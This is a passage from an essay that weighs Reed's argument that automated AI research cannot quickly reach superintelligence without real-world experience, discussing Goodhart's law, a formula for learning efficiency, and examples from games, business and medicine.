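Reed doesn't think simulation would fill the gap. One reason is that an AI in a closed data centre could measure its progress only by tests, and a score stops being a good measure once it becomes the target (Goodhart's law). He cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that pass an automatic grader. His other reason is that some of the information does not exist yet. For example, whether people will buy a product depends on preferences they may form only when they see it. He concludes that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field, because AI would first have to work in those fields.

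The best reply is that better learners need less practice. Someone who becomes prime minister has never done the job before, and relies on years of doing other things. A rough formula shows how this helps:

attempts needed ≥ (information the skill requires − information already known) / information gained per attempt

Suppose a skill requires 1,000 bits of information. A novice who knows 200 of them and gains one bit per attempt needs at least 800 attempts. A learner with wide experience might know 950 and gain five bits per attempt, so ten attempts could be enough. For example, a founder who learns only that investors refused gains at most one bit, but a founder who understands the investors' questions learns much more from the same meeting.

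Reed anticipates this reply and answers that learning more efficiently doesn't help where there are no relevant data, and that nobody could develop an excellent learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. His essay appeared in May 2026, when the best models scored under one per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Four months later, Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. This is some evidence that developers can improve a model's ability to learn without giving it practice in each new domain. But those games respond immediately to every action and let players try again, which is generally not true of dealing with investors or treating patients.

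The reply doesn't refute his point about information that doesn't exist yet, because this is the case of the third sibling again. Even a brilliant learner would have to show a new product to some customers, though it might need only ten instead of a thousand. How much this slows AI down depends on the field. In mathematics, a system can get nearly all the experience it needs by computing, but in medicine, even a system that always chose the most informative trial would have to wait for the patients to get better or worse.
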